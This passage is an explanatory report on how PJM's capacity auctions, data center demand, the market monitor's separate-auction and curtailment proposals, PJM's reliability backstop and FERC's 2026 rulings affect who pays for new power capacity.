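When an auction closes, PJM must pay the clearing price to every seller whose offer it accepted, and those sellers must provide the capacity. PJM's auctions have already set capacity prices through May 31, 2029. By the monitor's estimates, data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, and about $16 billion of that was still to be paid on December 1, 2026.

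"Not reversible" is a fair description of the auctions PJM has already held, although PJM can recover a little by selling surplus capacity in its smaller follow-up auctions. A rule change could still lower the price in future auctions.

### The monitor's remedy

The monitor wants new data centers to pay for new power plants instead of competing with everyone else for existing ones. Monitoring Analytics' *PJM CIFP Proposal* (October 2025) presented this as a market solution that would avoid "a massive wealth transfer".

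The monitor also argued that PJM should make data centers wait until there is enough capacity to serve them. It filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM has the authority to do this. FERC denied the complaint, saying it was dealing with the same issues in other proceedings, according to RTO Insider.

The monitor's later plan puts the obligation on suppliers. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), from June, would have them require each new data center to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant. Data centers that don't find a plant themselves would go into a separate auction:

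1. **Data centers state what they need.** Each one of 5 MW or more gives its location and the capacity it wants, and PJM adds a reserve margin. Neither PJM nor the utilities forecast anything.
2. **Developers offer new plants.** A plant has to be in the same part of the grid as the data center and able to follow its use hour by hour. A solar farm wouldn't qualify alone, but one with batteries could.
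3. **PJM clears the auction at a single price.** The maximum depends on the full cost of a new gas turbine. If there are too few plants, the data centers that bid the most get the capacity.
4. **PJM matches plants with data centers.** Each pair then signs a contract for 15 years.

The main auction would cover only ordinary customers and data centers already running on June 1, 2026. Data centers with contracts would join later main auctions along with their plants, which would have to offer their capacity at a price of zero.

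The last option is for data centers that have no new power plant. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed Limited Curtailment Alternative V2* (2026) would let them connect if they agreed that PJM could reduce their supply before it called on customers who are paid to use less in an emergency. The data centers would still pay the full price for capacity, and they could stay on these terms for no more than three years. The monitor acknowledges that data centers don't want to be cut off, and is counting on that to push them toward new plants.

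### Who should be on the other side of the contract?

A 15-year contract is risky for whoever has to pay. The data center might close or never open, and the plant might be late or fail. The monitor wants only the data center and the plant's owner to bear these risks.

If PJM or a utility signed the contract instead, its other customers would have to cover the payments when a data center dropped out. Monitoring Analytics' *Backstop auction design proposal version 2* (2026) raised this objection in February, while PJM was starting to design its own auction.

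PJM's version is a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It would buy enough new capacity to fill the gap left by the 2028/2029 auction, with commitments of up to 15 years. PJM planned to rank offers by how soon each plant could deliver and how little it would cost, according to its *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026).

| | Monitor's separate auction | PJM's backstop |
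|---|---|---|
| Amount to buy | What new data centers ask for, plus a reserve | The shortfall from the 2028/2029 auction, after an update |
| Who owes the money | The data center | Electricity suppliers |
| New data centers in the main auction | Only with their own new plants | Yes |
| Who pays if a data center never opens | The two parties to its contract | Suppliers, and through them their customers |

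The monitor also objects to buying only enough capacity to cover the shortfall. PJM was 6,831 MW short for 2028/2029, but its forecast included 16,436 MW of data center load beyond what was already in its historical data. A 6,831 MW backstop would leave much of the new load competing with households in the main auction.

The region with four power plants shows why this matters. With a $200 cap, its main auction was 3 MW short of the 98 MW it needed, which included 5 MW for data centers. Suppose a new plant would cost $400 per MW, and data centers pay the whole cost of any new capacity:

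| Daily cost | Data centers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop for the missing 3 MW | $1,600 | $18,600 |
| Separate auction for all 5 MW | $2,000 | $9,300 |

Data centers pay for the new plant in both cases. With the backstop, though, they still need 2 MW from the main auction, which keeps the price at $200 for everyone. With the separate auction, they need nothing from the existing plants, and the price for other customers falls to $100.

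The difference could disappear once the new plant opens. If the plant offered its 3 MW at zero in later auctions, the region could meet its needs without the oil turbine, and the price would return to $100. The price would stay there only if demand stopped growing. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70,000 MW by 2038, about ten times the shortfall.

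### Objections to the monitor's plan

The monitor's plan treats customers differently depending on when they arrive. A data center that opened in May 2026 could keep buying capacity from existing plants at the main auction price, while an identical one that opened in July would have to pay for a new plant. The monitor considers this fair because the later data center creates the need for new capacity. But the earlier one uses as much of the existing supply, and the monitor counts its load as a cause of high prices in its estimates.

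A strict rule could also delay data centers for years, because equipment shortages and slow permits would hold up the new plants that the monitor wants data centers to pay for. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro agreed with the monitor that PJM has no way to moderate the growth in demand, RTO Insider reported, but he opposed "rationing" connections to the grid and wanted PJM to bring new capacity online faster.

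The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, and P3, which represents plant owners, both asked FERC to dismiss the monitor's complaint, according to Particle News' *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC To Toss Market Monitor’s Large‑Load*. Plant owners have an interest in the outcome because taking data centers out of the main auction would lower the price their existing plants receive.

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies couldn't keep that promise under PJM's current rules and that only a separate auction would let them. The small example supports his first claim, because a data center can pay every charge PJM sends it and still raise the price for everyone else.

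### What happened to the backstop

Politicians pushed for a backstop. On January 16, 2026, members of President Trump's cabinet and governors from both parties urged PJM to hold an emergency auction, and PJM's board called for a backstop the same day, according to Energy Connects' *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability*.

Under the plan with the most support among PJM's members, utilities and other suppliers, and possibly data centers themselves, would have told PJM how much to buy, Utility Dive reported. PJM's staff instead proposed buying enough to cover the shortfall from the main auction, and PJM filed that version with FERC on July 31.

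PJM offered to pay an average of up to $555 per MW-day, according to the American Public Power Association. That is 71 percent more than the $325 that existing plants will receive in 2028/2029. If PJM bought all 6,831 MW at that maximum price, the cost would be about $1.4 billion a year.

PJM intended large new loads to bear this cost, but it doesn't bill them directly. It would pass the charges to utilities, and state regulators would have to ensure that data centers paid (Energy-Storage.news, *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*). PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers. If a state did nothing, households could end up paying part of the bill. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the state's customers could face up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

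FERC had similar concerns. On September 29 it accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months and opened a review of how PJM would divide the cost, what collateral suppliers would post and what companies would owe if they left PJM. FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of waiting for the review to finish, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

PJM (2026) did so on October 29. The new version divides the cost among zones by how much their large loads are expected to grow between summer 2026 and the 2028/2029 delivery year. Suppliers that leave PJM would keep paying for the rest of the commitment. PJM now plans to take offers from March 1 to 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10.

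The new formula directs more of the cost to places where data centers are growing. It still relies on a forecast and charges suppliers, so it doesn't resolve the monitor's main objection.

By then, the shortfall was in doubt. In November, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW. At PJM's price limit, that would cost about $0.13 billion a year instead of $1.4 billion.

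A revision that large, less than four months after the auction, supports critics who say the forecasts were too high. But it probably wouldn't have lowered the auction price. Even if PJM had been only 630 MW short of the capacity it required, the price would most likely still have reached the cap.

### Connecting data centers before there is enough power

PJM's other plan, "connect and manage", would have let large new customers connect without matching new capacity if they accepted power cuts when supplies ran short. Data centers could have opened sooner, and those that brought their own capacity would have avoided the cuts.

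The monitor had proposed something similar, but thought PJM's version would fail in practice. Local utilities carry out most emergency cuts, and they can't easily single out the data centers that lack capacity. In June, PJM changed the plan to leave the cuts to the states. The monitor replied that without clear rules in advance, other customers might lose power instead.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found PJM's approach to cutting off large loads intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC kept only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers.

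The decision also suggests that the monitor's plan could run into trouble, since it would treat new data centers even more strictly. The monitor believes it has avoided the conflict with the states by placing the duty on suppliers, under an agreement that FERC oversees. That might settle the question of authority, but the monitor would still have to justify treating new data centers differently from old ones.

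Some states are acting on their own. New Jersey has passed a law that Lahvis and colleagues expect will help make data centers bear the costs and risks of serving them. State laws can change how a utility divides its costs among customers, but not the clearing price in PJM's auction.

### The longer price cap

In April 2026, FERC extended the price cap and floor to the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. It found that the limits would protect customers and still let PJM signal a need for more capacity, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

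The cap has saved customers money, but it gives plant owners less reason to invest. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said extending the cap was "effectively freezing scarcity revenues" for existing plants, according to Energy Central's *Scoping out Trump’s PJM data center auction plan*.

After the July auction reached the price cap and left a larger shortfall than the one before, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). In such a loop, each measure to hold down prices would discourage new supply, leading to another shortage and another measure. The worry is reasonable, but PJM itself concluded in May that a higher price for a single year might not bring in many plants either.

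### PJM's three paths

PJM's paper from May 2026, *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, set out three ways to replace the present system. Lahvis and colleagues list them as:

- **Stabilized markets and long-term contracts.** Developers would get a more predictable income than a one-year price provides. The risk is that customers would be committed for years to plants they might not need.
- **Differential reliability.** Customers would no longer all get the same protection from shortages. This resembles the monitor's idea of cutting off data centers that have no new plant, and could meet the same legal objections.
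- **An energy market transition.** Plants would earn more from selling electricity and less from capacity payments, as in Texas, and customers would be more exposed to price spikes.

Each of these would take years to introduce, so none could affect the prices that PJM has already set through May 2029.

In July, FERC's chairman warned that the agency would impose reforms if PJM didn't adopt changes by September (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*). Many of those involved wanted a more independent board and more influence for the states, which would change who makes PJM's decisions but not who pays for data centers. In October, the US Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them (US Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*).

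### The December 2026 auction

PJM scheduled its auction for 2029/2030 for December 9 to 15, 2026, with new data centers still in the forecast. On November 27, the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone it. They argued that PJM would buy capacity for data centers that might never open. FERC had not ruled by December 7, according to Liu (2026), in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*.

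The monitor had also objected to the December date. PJM and its board wanted to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

The capacity price can't go above $337.83 per MW-day or below $181.91. If PJM buys about as much capacity as it did in July, the total cost will be roughly $9.2 billion to $17.1 billion. Removing data centers from the forecast could therefore save at most about $7.9 billion, unless FERC also removed the floor, as the monitor wants. The advocates' warning that billions are at stake is plausible. PJM is right that the cap limits the damage, but the cap is slightly higher than the price customers are paying now.

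Another delay would leave developers less time to respond to the price. PJM is still catching up with its three-year schedule, and a statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000* describes it as having been in "a constant state of triage".

Exelon, which owns several large utilities in PJM, asked FERC to replace the three-year schedule with a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year. Howland (2026) reported the request in November in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. PJM would then have a much better idea of which data centers were really opening, but nobody would have time to build a large plant in response to the price.
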